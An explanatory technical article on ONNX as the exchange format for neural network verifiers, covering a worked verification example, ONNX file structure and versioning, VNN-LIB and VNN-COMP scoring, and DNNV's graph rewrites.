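# Intermediate representations for machine-learning models in verification tools: ONNX and the need for a neutral format

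## How a trained model reaches a verifier

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set, or to find an input that violates it. A proof covers the whole set, while testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. This appeals to engineers who want to use networks in aircraft and other machines where one bad output can kill people.

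A verifier reads a description of the network from a file. Most current verifiers expect ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that Facebook and Microsoft introduced in 2017 for moving models between software packages. The proof applies to the function that the file describes. Whether the proof also holds for the trained network or the deployed program depends on how the file was produced and how precisely it specifies the function.

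### The verification problem

Take a network as a function f that turns a list of m numbers into a list of n numbers. A property of f has a precondition P, which picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition Q, which states what must hold of the output. The verification problem is to decide whether

for all x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that P and Q are mostly linear inequalities in practice. The verifier tries either to find a counterexample, an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false, or to prove that none exists. This problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so the verifier's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and it may stop without an answer.

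The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a network for avoiding mid-air collisions. It takes five measurements that relate an aircraft to an intruder (distance, angles, speeds) and returns one of five advisories. Its designers wrote nine properties. Property 3 requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". Here P is a set of intervals for the five inputs, and Q is a constraint on which advisory the network returns. Robustness, the other standard example, fixes one input x̂ and requires that every x within a small distance ε of x̂ gives an output within δ of f(x̂).

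### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1. It computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 + h2

where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number by the range it can take and carries the ranges forward. Both x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 − 1 range from −1 to 1, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but useless here because it is more than 1.5. Interval arithmetic does not track the fact that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs. They cannot both reach 1 at once, because h1 would need x2 to be 0 and h2 would need it to be 1.

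A more precise method keeps the inputs in the formula. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line that joins its two endpoints, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. This gives h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x2 and gives y ≤ x1 + 1/2. This is at most 1.5, exactly the limit the property sets, so the property holds.

Splitting into cases gives the exact answer. If both ReLUs are active, y = 2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1. If only one is active, y is either x1 − x2 or x1 + x2 − 1, which are also at most 1. If neither is active, y is 0. The maximum is therefore 1, and y reaches it everywhere on the edge x1 = 1. Two ReLUs give four cases, and n ReLUs can give 2ⁿ, so a verifier can do only a limited amount of case-splitting on a large network.

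### From formulas to a graph

Software stores such a network as operations on tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions; a vector has one and a matrix has two. An operator is a type of operation, such as matrix multiplication, convolution or ReLU. In a model's computation graph, each node applies an operator and each edge is a tensor passed between nodes. The graph is called an intermediate representation (IR) when it is used to pass the model from the framework that trained it to the tools that analyse or run it.

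The worked network needs two ONNX operators, Relu and Gemm (short for general matrix multiplication). The reference page for ONNX's *Gemm* gives the formula Y = alpha · A′ · B′ + beta · C, where alpha and beta are 1 by default, and A′ and B′ are the inputs A and B, transposed if the node asks for it. Put the inputs in a row x = [x1, x2] and store four tensors:

W1 = [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], b1 = [0, −1], W2 = [[1], [1]], b2 = [0].

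The graph then has three nodes:

```
Gemm(x, W1, b1)  ->  z
Relu(z)          ->  h
Gemm(h, W2, b2)  ->  y
```

An exporter (software that writes a framework's model to the exchange format) might just as well produce five nodes, with MatMul for the product and Add for the bias:

```
MatMul(x, W1)    ->  u
Add(u, b1)       ->  z
Relu(z)          ->  h
MatMul(h, W2)    ->  v
Add(v, b2)       ->  y
```

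Over the real numbers, the two graphs compute the same function, so a proof about one also holds for the other. However, an importer (the code that reads the format into a tool's internal form) may support Gemm but not MatMul, or recognise a layer only when its nodes come in a particular pattern. On hardware that rounds its results, the two graphs' outputs can also differ in the last digits.

### What an ONNX file contains

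The ONNX IR specification defines the file as a set of nested parts. The table shows these parts for the three-node version.

| Part | What it holds | In the worked network |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The outermost record: graph, version numbers, name of the tool that wrote the file | One graph |
| Graph | Named inputs and outputs, a list of nodes, the initializers | Input x of shape [1, 2], output y of shape [1, 1] |
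| Node | One call to an operator, with the names of its inputs and outputs | Gemm, taking x, W1 and b1 and giving z |
| Initializer | A stored tensor, normally trained weights | W1, b1, W2, b2 |
| Attribute | A constant setting on a node | alpha = 1, beta = 1, transB = 0 |
| Data type | The kind of number in a tensor | 32-bit floating point |
| Opset | The numbered version of the operator list | 28 |
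| IR version | The numbered version of the file structure itself | 14 |

Nodes are connected by shared names. For example, the first Gemm node's output is named z, and the Relu node lists z as its input. Every node output must have a unique name. The nodes must also be listed in topological order, which means that no node takes its input from a node further down. A tool can therefore process the list from top to bottom, with each node's inputs already available. This order is convenient for a verifier that carries ranges forward.

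Some of the rules matter more to a proof than to ordinary use. An initializer is a constant only if its name is absent from the list of graph inputs. If W1 appears in both places, the stored values are defaults, and the runtime (the software that executes the model) may allow the caller to replace them. If a verifier treats W1 as fixed, its proof covers only the values it used. A file may also give the first dimension of x as a variable N, for the number of inputs in a batch, and a verifier that needs a fixed number of unknowns must use a specific value for N. Large weights may be stored in a separate file, with an optional checksum, so the model that a proof refers to can consist of several files.

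ONNX's data types include floating-point numbers from 4 to 64 bits, signed and unsigned integers, complex numbers, Booleans and text, but not real numbers. A verifier that computes with exact reals, as in the hand calculation above, therefore interprets the model in a way the file does not specify, and a property it proves can fail on actual hardware because of rounding.

An ONNX file states both an IR version and an opset because ONNX's specification uses "IR" for the graph structure and data types together, and documents the operators separately. The IR version determines how to parse the file's records, and the opset defines what an operator such as "Gemm" means. An implementation has to support every operator in the opset that a model imports, or reject the model.

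Changes to the Gemm operator show why a file states its opset number. Up to opset 6, a Gemm node needed a special attribute before its bias could be stretched to fit the output. From opset 7 the stretching is automatic. The definition is the same from opset 13 to opset 28 and requires input A to be a matrix, which is why x above has shape [1, 2] rather than [2]. Version 29 of the operator, which the online documentation already describes, also accepts a vector. So a file that gives the worked network's input as a vector of length 2 is valid under opset 29 but not opset 28.

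ONNX's versioning rules require a new operator version and a new opset for any change to an operator's semantics, so an old file should keep its meaning. The rules make an exception for clarifying an ambiguity in the specification "to match prevailing implementation practice". The behaviour of existing software can therefore determine what a file means where the specification was unclear, without any change to the opset number.

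### What ONNX was built for, and who runs it

ONNX was meant to move models from research into products. Quiñonero Candela (2017), in *Facebook and Microsoft introduce new open ecosystem for interchangeable AI frameworks*, explained that Facebook's researchers worked in PyTorch, a framework made for quick experiments, while its products ran on Caffe2, which engineers had tuned for speed and for weak hardware such as phones. Teams elsewhere handled the same kind of divide by translating models by hand or making researchers work inside the production system. ONNX let Facebook export a model from PyTorch as a file and run it in Caffe2. Microsoft, whose Cognitive Toolkit was the third framework to join, added in its own announcement that hardware makers could write their optimisations once for the shared format instead of separately for each framework. Neither announcement mentions verification.

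In November 2019 ONNX moved to the LF AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The LF AI Foundation presented the move as a step towards a "vendor-neutral open format standard" (LF AI Foundation, 2019). By then more than 30 companies supported the format. The community elects a steering committee every year to run the project. According to ONNX, the 2024–25 members came from Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia, Intel and AMD. These companies build or run inference software and chips, and the project's description reflects their priorities, since it still gives inference as the current focus.

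ONNX published its current release, 1.23.2, on October 6, 2026. The 1.23 series has opset 28 and IR version 14, according to ONNX's *API Reference*. The newest opset was 26 in April, when Fehlner (2026) published *ONNX v1.21.0 Released*, and by early November the development builds were already numbered 1.24.0. A verifier's importer has to keep up with these changes or it will fall behind the versions exporters write.

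### Three models and the gap between them

Between training and use, a network exists in at least three forms. The training model lives inside the framework, as code and weights. The exchanged model is what the ONNX file describes. The deployed model is the program that finally runs, perhaps on a server through a general-purpose runtime, perhaps as compiled code on a small chip. The verifier sees only the one in the middle. Cordeiro and colleagues mark the difference by writing f for the original network and f\* for its ONNX translation. What a verifier decides is then

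for all x: if P(x), then Q(f\*(x)),

and nothing in that formula mentions f. ONNX offers no way back from f\* to f either. Yet most publications in the field, Cordeiro and colleagues observe, silently assume that a guarantee about f\* extends to f. They call the distance between the two the implementation gap.

Exporting a model to a file can go wrong even when every tool works as designed. A PyTorch model is a program that can contain branches. The 2017 exporter ran the program once and recorded the operations that occurred, a method called tracing. Quiñonero Candela gives the example of code that computes z as x + y if some complicated condition holds and as x · y otherwise. The trace contains only the branch that ran, say x + y. This is harmless if the condition always has the same result, as it often does when it depends only on the size of the input. If the result can vary, the file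 represents a different function from the program, and a proof about the file does not cover the missing branch.

The runtime that loads the file may restructure the graph to make it faster, for instance by fusing a convolution with the normalisation that follows it. On a graphics processor, it may also choose among several algorithms for the same convolution. Cordeiro and colleagues cite measurements of the differences between supposedly identical systems. One group found a 2.9% difference in accuracy when it repeated the same training run on different platforms, and another found a 6% difference when it compared whole image-recognition pipelines. These figures show that platforms matter, but they don't isolate the effect of conversion, because the first concerns training and the second includes camera noise.

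Suppose the training model uses the same biases as the worked network but multiplies its inputs by V = [[1, −1], [1, 1]], the transpose of W1. Its first ReLU then receives x1 + x2, and its second receives x2 − x1 − 1, which is never positive on the allowed inputs. So y = x1 + x2, which reaches 2 when both inputs are 1, and the property "y is at most 1.5" is false. If the exporter writes V to the file correctly but sets the attribute transB to 1 by mistake, the exported network multiplies its inputs by the transpose of V, which is W1. The verifier then correctly proves that y is at most 1.5 for the exported network, even though the property is false for the trained one.

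The same mistake in the other direction does less harm. If the training model is the worked network, the file holds V with transB correctly set to 1, and the verifier's importer ignores the attribute, the verifier will report a counterexample at x1 = x2 = 1 with y = 2. Running the real network on that input gives 1, which exposes the fault. A user can replay a counterexample on the deployed model because it is a single input, but a proof covers infinitely many inputs and cannot be checked this way. Faults that produce false alarms therefore tend to be noticed, while faults that produce false proofs can stay hidden. A verifier's soundness, the guarantee that whatever it reports as proved is true of the network it analyzed, is not enough by itself because that network may differ from the trained one.

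A conversion can be faithful without producing identical outputs. Suppose the deployed program's output never differs from the exchanged model's by more than δ on the allowed inputs. The case split above proved y ≤ 1 for the exchanged model, so the deployed output is at most 1 + δ, and the property still holds for any δ up to 0.5. The straight-line bound of 1.5 was enough for the exchanged model but leaves no room for any difference. Obtaining δ is difficult because it has to hold for every allowed input, which a comparison on test inputs cannot establish.

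Verifying the deployed code directly would avoid the chain, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that existing software verifiers struggle with the scale and complexity of neural network code. For networks of any substantial size, researchers can currently prove properties only of an intermediate form, so the quality of that form matters.

### One format in place of many converters

Without a common format, every pairing of a framework with a verifier needs its own converter, so N frameworks and M verifiers need N × M converters. With a common format, each framework needs one exporter and each verifier one importer, or N + M in all. For four frameworks and twelve verifiers (Cordeiro and colleagues count more than a dozen verifiers), that is 16 pieces of software instead of 48, and a thirteenth verifier needs one importer instead of four converters. Small research groups write most verifiers,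 and this saving may determine whether anyone outside the group can use the tool. If the common format is also the deployment format, the same file can go to both the verifier and the runtime, which removes one conversion that could introduce errors.

N + M converters are enough only if all of them interpret the file the same way. Someone writing a direct converter can look at both ends and resolve any ambiguity between them, but someone writing an exporter doesn't know which importers will read the file. If two importers resolve an ambiguity differently, somebody has to test every combination again, so the effort grows as N × M after all. A fault in a popular exporter also affects every verifier that reads its files. How much work the shared format saves therefore depends on how precisely it defines what its files mean.

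People call ONNX neutral in several senses. Its governance makes it independent of vendors, since no single company can change the format for its own benefit. This has been true since at least 2019, although a handful of large firms hold most of its committee seats. The design of ONNX also makes it largely independent of tools. The specification does not prescribe whether a model runs through an interpreter, a code generator or hardware, and it does not require frameworks to use the format internally.

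Independence from any implementation is a stricter requirement. The format's own definition must determine which function a file denotes, so that when two programs compute different outputs from the same file and input, a reader can find out which is wrong without consulting a third program. ONNX is weaker on this point. Its versioning rules describe operators as abstract interfaces, a contract between the author of a model and the software that runs it, but much of the contract is prose, and Cordeiro and colleagues found that for some operators it refers the reader to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details. The first two kinds of independence are mostly enough for deployment, because a team can run its model and compare outputs. A verifier's result covers every input in a set, so it needs a format whose meaning doesn't depend on any single framework, verifier or runtime.

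## From one format per verifier to ONNX as the shared input, 2017 onward

Reluplex, one of the first neural network verifiers, appeared in 2017, the same year as ONNX, and read a text format called NNET. Most verifiers released over the next few years had their own formats. A group testing a new algorithm only needed to load its own networks, so it had little reason to support other groups' formats. In 2021, *DNNV*, by Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, listed the inputs that 13 verifiers accepted and presented a tool that translates ONNX models for all of them.

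| Verifier | Network format | Where the property goes |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | NNET | In the verifier's source code |
| Neurify | Its own variant of NNET | In the verifier's source code |
| Planet, BaB, BaBSB | RLV | RLV |
| MIPVerify | Julia program | Julia program |
| DeepZono, DeepPoly, RefineZono, RefinePoly (the ERAN toolkit) | Two ERAN formats, or part of ONNX | ERAN's Python interface |
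| Marabou | NNET, or part of ONNX | Marabou's Python interface |
| VeriNet | Neurify's NNET, or part of ONNX | VeriNet's Python interface |
| nnenum | Part of ONNX | nnenum's Python interface |

Seven of the 13 tools read ONNX, but each supported only some of its operators, and the selection varied by tool. ERAN handled 22 operators, nnenum 15, and Marabou and VeriNet 12 each. A user with an ONNX file still had to find out which tools could load it and then rewrite the property for each one.

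### What the early formats could hold

An NNET file is a list of numbers in a fixed order. The worked network from the previous section looks like this (the notes on the right are not part of the file):

```
2,2,1,2,     layers, inputs, outputs, widest layer
2,2,1,       size of each layer, inputs first
0,           unused flag
0,0,         smallest value of each input
1,1,         largest value of each input
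0,0,0,       means of the inputs and the output
1,1,1,       ranges of the inputs and the output
1,-1,        weights into h1
1,1,         weights into h2
0,           bias of h1
-1,          bias of h2
1,1,         weights into y
0,           bias of y
```

The file has no field for an operator. Every layer is fully connected, and the program that reads the file applies ReLU after each layer except the last. The format therefore cannot express a sigmoid or a connection that skips a layer, and it can express a convolution only as an expanded, full weight matrix that is mostly zeros. The file also doesn't give a data type or a version number.

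In exchange, the format leaves little to misread. The only real risk is in the two lines of means and ranges, which are used to normalise the inputs and scale the output back. A parser that applies them loads a different function from one that ignores them, unless all means are 0 and all ranges are 1, as they are here.

The ACAS Xu networks suit NNET well. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs, so a file needs to describe only that structure and 13,305 weights and biases. Neurify's developers also wanted to verify image networks, so their variant of the format allows convolutional layers, but only with the convolutions first, fully connected layers after them, and ReLU throughout.

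The verifier Planet uses a language called RLV, which describes the network and the property together, and BaB and BaBSB reused it. MIPVerify has no file format, so its users build the network and the property in a Julia program. ERAN had one format for networks from PyTorch and another for networks from TensorFlow.

Properties were often harder to move between verifiers than networks. Shriver and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies pictures of clothing. If it classifies an image as a coat, its score for "pullover" must be at least its score for "sneaker". To check this with Neurify, a user has to write new code and recompile the verifier. MIPVerify expects robustness properties, so the user has to reformulate this one first.

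### ACAS Xu and DAVE

ACAS Xu became the field's standard benchmark because researchers kept converting it to new formats. It began as NNET files, with the properties written into Reluplex's code. Researchers then converted it to RLV for BaB and BaBSB, and to ONNX for RefineZono, whose code also contained the properties. Two papers reporting results on "ACAS Xu" could therefore have used different files and different statements of the properties, and their results were comparable only if every conversion was faithful.

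The annual competition VNN-COMP now maintains the benchmark in a fixed form. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 45 networks and ten properties, one more property than Cordeiro and colleagues count. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which gives 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

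Neurify's developers published DAVE, a network that steers a car from camera images, with 200 properties. They stored the network in their own variant of the NNET format and put the properties inside the verifier. Shriver and colleagues called DAVE a "potentially great benchmark", but no other verifier had used it by the time they wrote, which they attributed to the format. DAVE is also not among the benchmarks of the 2025 or 2026 competition.

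### One pair of files for everyone

VNN-COMP started in 2020, and since 2021 its organisers have required an ONNX file for the network and a VNN-LIB file for the property. They followed the example of SMT-LIB, the common language for SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution. VNN-COMP (2022) listed standard model formats among its goals and credited SMT-LIB with helping SMT solving advance. The 2024 edition, summarised in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), kept both formats.

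VNN-LIB 1.0 borrows its syntax from SMT-LIB. For the worked network and the property "y is at most 1.5", the file would be:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 1.5))
```

The last line describes a violation, which here includes y = 1.5. The verifier looks for input and output values that satisfy every line and agree with the network. It returns "sat" if it finds some, meaning a counterexample exists, and "unsat" if it proves that there are none, meaning the property holds. The file names the network's inputs and outputs but contains nothing else about the network. It declares these variables as real numbers, while the tensors in the accompanying ONNX file usually hold 32-bit floating-point numbers.

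VNN-LIB was meant to cover the network as well as the property. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) defines the standard as SMT-LIB properties plus a list of 21 permitted ONNX operators. The list is restricted partly to exclude operators whose meaning was not understood well enough and could bring uncertainty into a proof. The standard also excludes recurrent networks and residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, but the paper planned to add both later. The competition had already included residual networks in its 2022 edition, so its benchmarks went beyond the standard by the time the paper appeared.

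The rule linking the two files was also inconsistent. A property may number the elements of a multidimensional input, such as an image, in a single sequence, X_0, X_1 and so on. Demarchi and colleagues prescribe row-major order, in which the last index changes fastest, but their formula makes the first index change fastest. For a tensor with two rows and three columns, the second element of the first row is X_1 according to their text and X_2 according to their formula. If a property's writer followed one and a verifier followed the other, the property could apply to the wrong pixels.

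VNN-LIB 1.0 came without a formal grammar or a standard parser, so tool developers had to settle such details themselves. The pair of files worked in practice because teams lost points in the competition if their tools misread the files.

### How the competition judges a verdict

Each VNN-COMP instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a group of related instances. A correct verdict, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, and a wrong verdict loses 150. A timeout, a crash or the answer "unknown" scores zero.

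For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers rely on counterexamples. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it. The organisers run the ONNX file on that input with the widely used ONNX Runtime and check the output against the property. If the violation is real, any tool that reported the property as proved loses points. Nobody checks the proofs, so a false one earns full points unless another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers would like to require machine-checkable proofs eventually.

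The rules also asked tools to state the network's output on the counterexample. Some tools omitted it, and others stated an output that differed from ONNX Runtime's. The organisers discarded all the stated outputs and used the runtime's. This was a reasonable way to score a competition, but it makes ONNX Runtime the authority on what an ONNX file means, and a neutral format should remove that dependence. The discarded outputs were also the most direct evidence of how often verifiers and the runtime compute different results from the same file, and the organisers did not publish how many differed.

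### Which tools could run which benchmarks

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. The table gives their results in the regular track, which consists of the 16 benchmarks that at least half the teams voted to include. The organisers scored the counterexamples twice, under a strict and a tolerant rule.

| Tool | Benchmarks with results | Instances decided (strict rule) | Wrong verdicts (strict rule) | Wrong verdicts (tolerant rule) |
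|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 16 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 15 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| NNV | 15 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 14 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 9 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

Fewer verifiers had results in the extended track, which takes the benchmarks with less support. Only α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, has results on the traffic-sign networks, which use an operator that reduces each number to its sign. It was also the only one with results on LSNC-ReLU, a drone-control benchmark with 275 parameters whose only activation function is ReLU, which every verifier in the field can handle. A missing result is therefore weak evidence that a tool doesn't support an operator, since the team may not have entered or the tool may have run out of time.

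A tool scores zero whether a file fails to load or the problem is too hard, so readers can't tell these causes apart from the scores. The teams' own descriptions in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), are more informative. Bright's developers report that it supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. Agate could not handle operators whose output shape depends on the input values, such as dynamic slicing. The nnenum team had just added some support for residual connections.

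SobolBox avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. It runs the model on many sample inputs, so it needs no rules of its own for each operator. But samples cannot cover every input, and the tool's developer describes its "unsat" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". To reason about all inputs at once, a verifier must know what each operator does.

The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,373 instances in 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, deciding 3,164 instances. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It entered every benchmark, which suggests that common input files help new tools compete quickly, although much of the speed was probably due to the agent.

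The organisers also ran benchmarks in VNN-LIB 2.0. All 24 regular benchmarks came in both the 1.0 and 2.0 versions. Ladner and colleagues report that tools handled most of the 2.0 files and fell back on the 1.0 version when a file used a construct they did not support, so the regular results do not show how well the tools handled the new language. Four of the six extended benchmarks are a better test because they existed only in 2.0. Each of the four contains 50 instances, and two are new tasks based on ACAS Xu.

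Six of the 13 tools scored in the extended track. Each benchmark is worth at most 100 points, so α,β-CROWN, with 600, and Vibecheck, with 574, must have scored on all six benchmarks. PyRAT, with 478, must have scored on at least five, including at least three of those available only in version 2.0. CORA entered only the two ACAS Xu benchmarks and earned 158. The networks themselves were still ONNX files, but these results show that several independent tools could read the new language within months of its release.

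### Contradictory verdicts

In 2025 the organisers first noticed that a counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another because the machines rounded differently, so they scored the results twice. The strict rule required a violation to reappear exactly when they reran the network, while the tolerant rule allowed a discrepancy of 10⁻⁶. The verifiers' answers were the same both times, but the number of wrong verdicts rose from 62 to 495. SobolBox accounted for most of the errors under either rule.

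The choice of rule could greatly change the scores on a single benchmark. CIFAR100, a set of image classifiers, has 200 instances. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, reported proofs for 190 of them, and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 instances received both verdicts. The published tables credit both tools in full under the strict rule, and NNV comes first. If the tolerant rule is used instead, 19 of NNV's proofs count as errors and its benchmark score drops to zero. The conflicting verdicts may be unrelated to the ONNX file, since NNV uses a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees for some larger networks.

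Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, consists of 50 instances, each with a counterexample hidden by the designers, so any proof is presumably false. Under the strict rule, NeuralSAT still received points for 12 proofs and CORA for 18, even though α,β-CROWN received points for counterexamples to all 50 instances. The tolerant rule correctly counted all 30 proofs as errors.

But a tolerance can also cause a correct proof to be penalised. The largest output of the network in the worked example is exactly 1, so the property "y is at most 1.0000005" is true. The input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives y = 1, which is 0.0000005 below the limit. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, this input counts as a counterexample, and every tool that proved the property is penalised. Some of the 495 verdicts counted as wrong may therefore have been correct.

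For 2026 the organisers changed the rule to require that a counterexample's input satisfy the precondition exactly. They run the network on that input, using a processor and fixed software versions (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and ONNX 1.21.0). If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and tools that claimed to have proved the property lose points. If the output only comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the counterexample still earns full points, but tools that claimed a proof are not penalised.

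The new rule protects correct proofs, but contradictory verdicts can still both earn points. For the property "y is at most 1.00005", a tool that proves it and a tool that offers x1 = 1, x2 = 0 as a counterexample each get 10 points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. They write that specifying the software makes a borderline result reproducible within the competition but cannot provide an "implementation-independent notion of validity".

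The 2026 count of wrong verdicts, 1,135, is even harder to interpret because it doesn't distinguish between mistakes in a tool's algorithm, misread ONNX files and garbled counterexamples. Agate has 955 of the wrong verdicts, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58. Agate's developer attributes its poor result in part to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. On a benchmark from Collins Aerospace, eight tools found counterexamples for 17 instances, and Agate received 17 penalties. It had probably reached the right verdict each time but written the wrong numbers to the file.

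### Benchmarks made to fit the tools

The networks in the competition often differ from the ones their designers would use. NN4Sys, a benchmark about databases and other computer systems, includes an index that was originally a tree of small networks, where the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. Verifiers do not support this switching well, so the proposers trained one larger network instead. The networks in TLLVerifyBench naturally have several parallel paths, but many tools accept only fully connected networks, so the ONNX files combine the paths into a single fully connected network with many zero weights. For the vision transformers, the proposers cut the number of layers to two or three and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation.

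Other changes to the networks work around limits of the property language, VNN-LIB 1.0. A benchmark about power grids needs sines and cosines to express whether a predicted power flow breaks physical limits. VNN-LIB 1.0 lacks these functions, so the proposers built the calculation into the network. In LinearizeNN, which concerns an aircraft taxiing on the ground, the permitted output depends on the input. The proposers added a connection that copies the input to the output so that the property can refer to both. In both cases the ONNX file contains part of the specification as well as the model, so a verifier that misreads an operator could change the property being checked as well as the network.

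The selection of benchmarks favours simple networks too. The competing teams vote on the benchmarks for the regular track, and have little reason to choose files their tools cannot load. In 15 of the 25 benchmarks of 2025, ReLU is the only activation function. High scores on these benchmarks show that the leading verifiers agree about a small set of common operators, but are not evidence about the rest of ONNX or about models exported without a verifier in mind.

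The benchmarks with known answers do not test whether verifiers read more complicated operators correctly. SoundnessBench deliberately uses only standard operators that most verifiers support, and SAT ReLU, the other main test of correctness, uses fully connected ReLU networks. The transformer benchmarks have more complicated operators, but their proposers removed most instances for which an attack could find a counterexample. If a verifier misread one of those operators and reported false proofs, the other tools would seldom have a counterexample to expose the error.

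## Translating a graph into what a verifier can read, 2019 onward

Software that runs a model needs to compute each operator's output from its input. A verifier also needs rules that carry a whole set of inputs through each operator, like the interval and straight-line bounds on ReLU in the worked network. Somebody has to derive each rule, prove it correct and write the code, and a shared file format does not reduce this work. Shriver and colleagues name the work as one reason verifiers lag behind new network designs.

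In 2021 the toolkit with the widest coverage, ERAN, had rules for 22 operators, while Shriver and colleagues' translator, DNNV, could read 31. The chip maker SiMa.ai's *Model Compatibility Guide* counts 200 operators in ONNX opset 17, so DNNV could read about a sixth of that number. Those 31 were still enough for almost every verification benchmark of the time, and for the image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet34.

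Later lists of supported operations are hard to compare because each tool counts different things. *NNV 2.0* (Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues) lists nine types of layer and six activation functions for the verifier NNV. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 types of non-linear constraint. Marabou's list omits matrix products and additions because the tool turns them into linear equations.

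Support can vary even within one tool. Marabou can compute bounds for all 12 types, but its other methods cover only some of them.

| Constraint in Marabou 2.0 | Exact search by cases | Stepwise refinement of an approximation | Proof certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, Max, Sign, absolute value, Leaky ReLU, disjunction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Round, Clip | Yes | No | No |
| Sigmoid, Tanh | No | Yes | No |
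| Softmax, product of two variables | No | No | No |

A network with a softmax will therefore load, but Marabou has only bounds to work with and may finish without an answer.

### How DNNV prepares a problem

DNNV takes an ONNX file, a property and the name of one of 13 verifiers. It simplifies the network, reduces the property to a form the verifier accepts, translates both into the verifier's input format and runs the verifier. It then converts the answer to "sat", "unsat", "unknown" or "error". For "sat", DNNV runs the network on the counterexample to confirm the violation, but it has no comparable check for "unsat".

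Users write the property in DNNP, a small language embedded in Python, which lets them reuse the code that prepared the training data. Shriver and colleagues give an example using Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The training code subtracts 0.2860 from each pixel and divides by 0.3530, so pixels between 0 and 1 reach the network as numbers between about −0.81 and 2.02. A permitted change of 0.1 in a pixel becomes about 0.28 at the network's input. DNNP does this conversion within the property, whereas users would have to do it themselves if the property were a file containing only numbers.

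Connecting a verifier to DNNV took little code. About 2,000 of its 8,400 lines deal with the 13 individual verifiers. Planet needed the most, 437 lines, and BaB and BaBSB the fewest, 89, because they reuse Planet's translator.

### Seven rewrites

DNNV simplifies a graph by replacing unusual operators with common ones that compute the same result.

| Rewrite | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|
| Fold batch normalisation | Merges a BatchNormalization node into the Conv or Gemm node before it, or turns it into a Conv node if there is none |
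| Remove identities | Deletes nodes that return their input unchanged, such as a Concat with a single input |
| Combine MatMul and Add | Replaces the pair with one Gemm node |
| Combine consecutive Gemm nodes | Replaces (xA + b)C + d with x(AC) + (bC + d) |
| Combine consecutive Conv nodes | Merges them if the first only scales and shifts each channel and neither pads its input |
| Bundle padding | Moves a separate Pad node into the Conv or MaxPool node after it |
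| Move activations backward | Places an activation function before a reshaping operation instead of after it |

The third rewrite turns the five-node version of the example network into the three-node version, so a verifier that supports only Gemm and Relu can load either file.

Each rewrite is correct only under certain conditions. For example, merging two Conv nodes can change the result if the first adds 0.5 to every pixel and the second surrounds its input with zeros. In the original graph, the border of the second node's input is 0. In the merged graph, the zeros would surround the original image, and the merged node would treat the border as if it had also gained 0.5. DNNV therefore does not merge Conv nodes when either one pads its input.

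Padding before a MaxPool node needs similar care. MaxPool slides a window over the input and keeps the largest number at each position. If a window covers −2, −3 and one padded cell, the maximum is 0 when a Pad node has written 0 into that cell. The maximum is −2 when the MaxPool node adds the padding itself and ignores padded cells, as PyTorch's version does. Shriver and colleagues do not mention this condition when they describe the rewrite. The last rewrite works for ReLU, which acts on each element separately and so gives the same result before and after a reshape, but not always for softmax, which depends on which elements share a row.

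### Folding batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network to make training easier. After training, it uses a fixed mean m, variance v, scale γ and shift β. For a linear layer with one input and one output, the two steps are

z = Wx + b
y = γ(z − m)/√v + β.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

y = (γW/√v)·x + γ(b − m)/√v + β.

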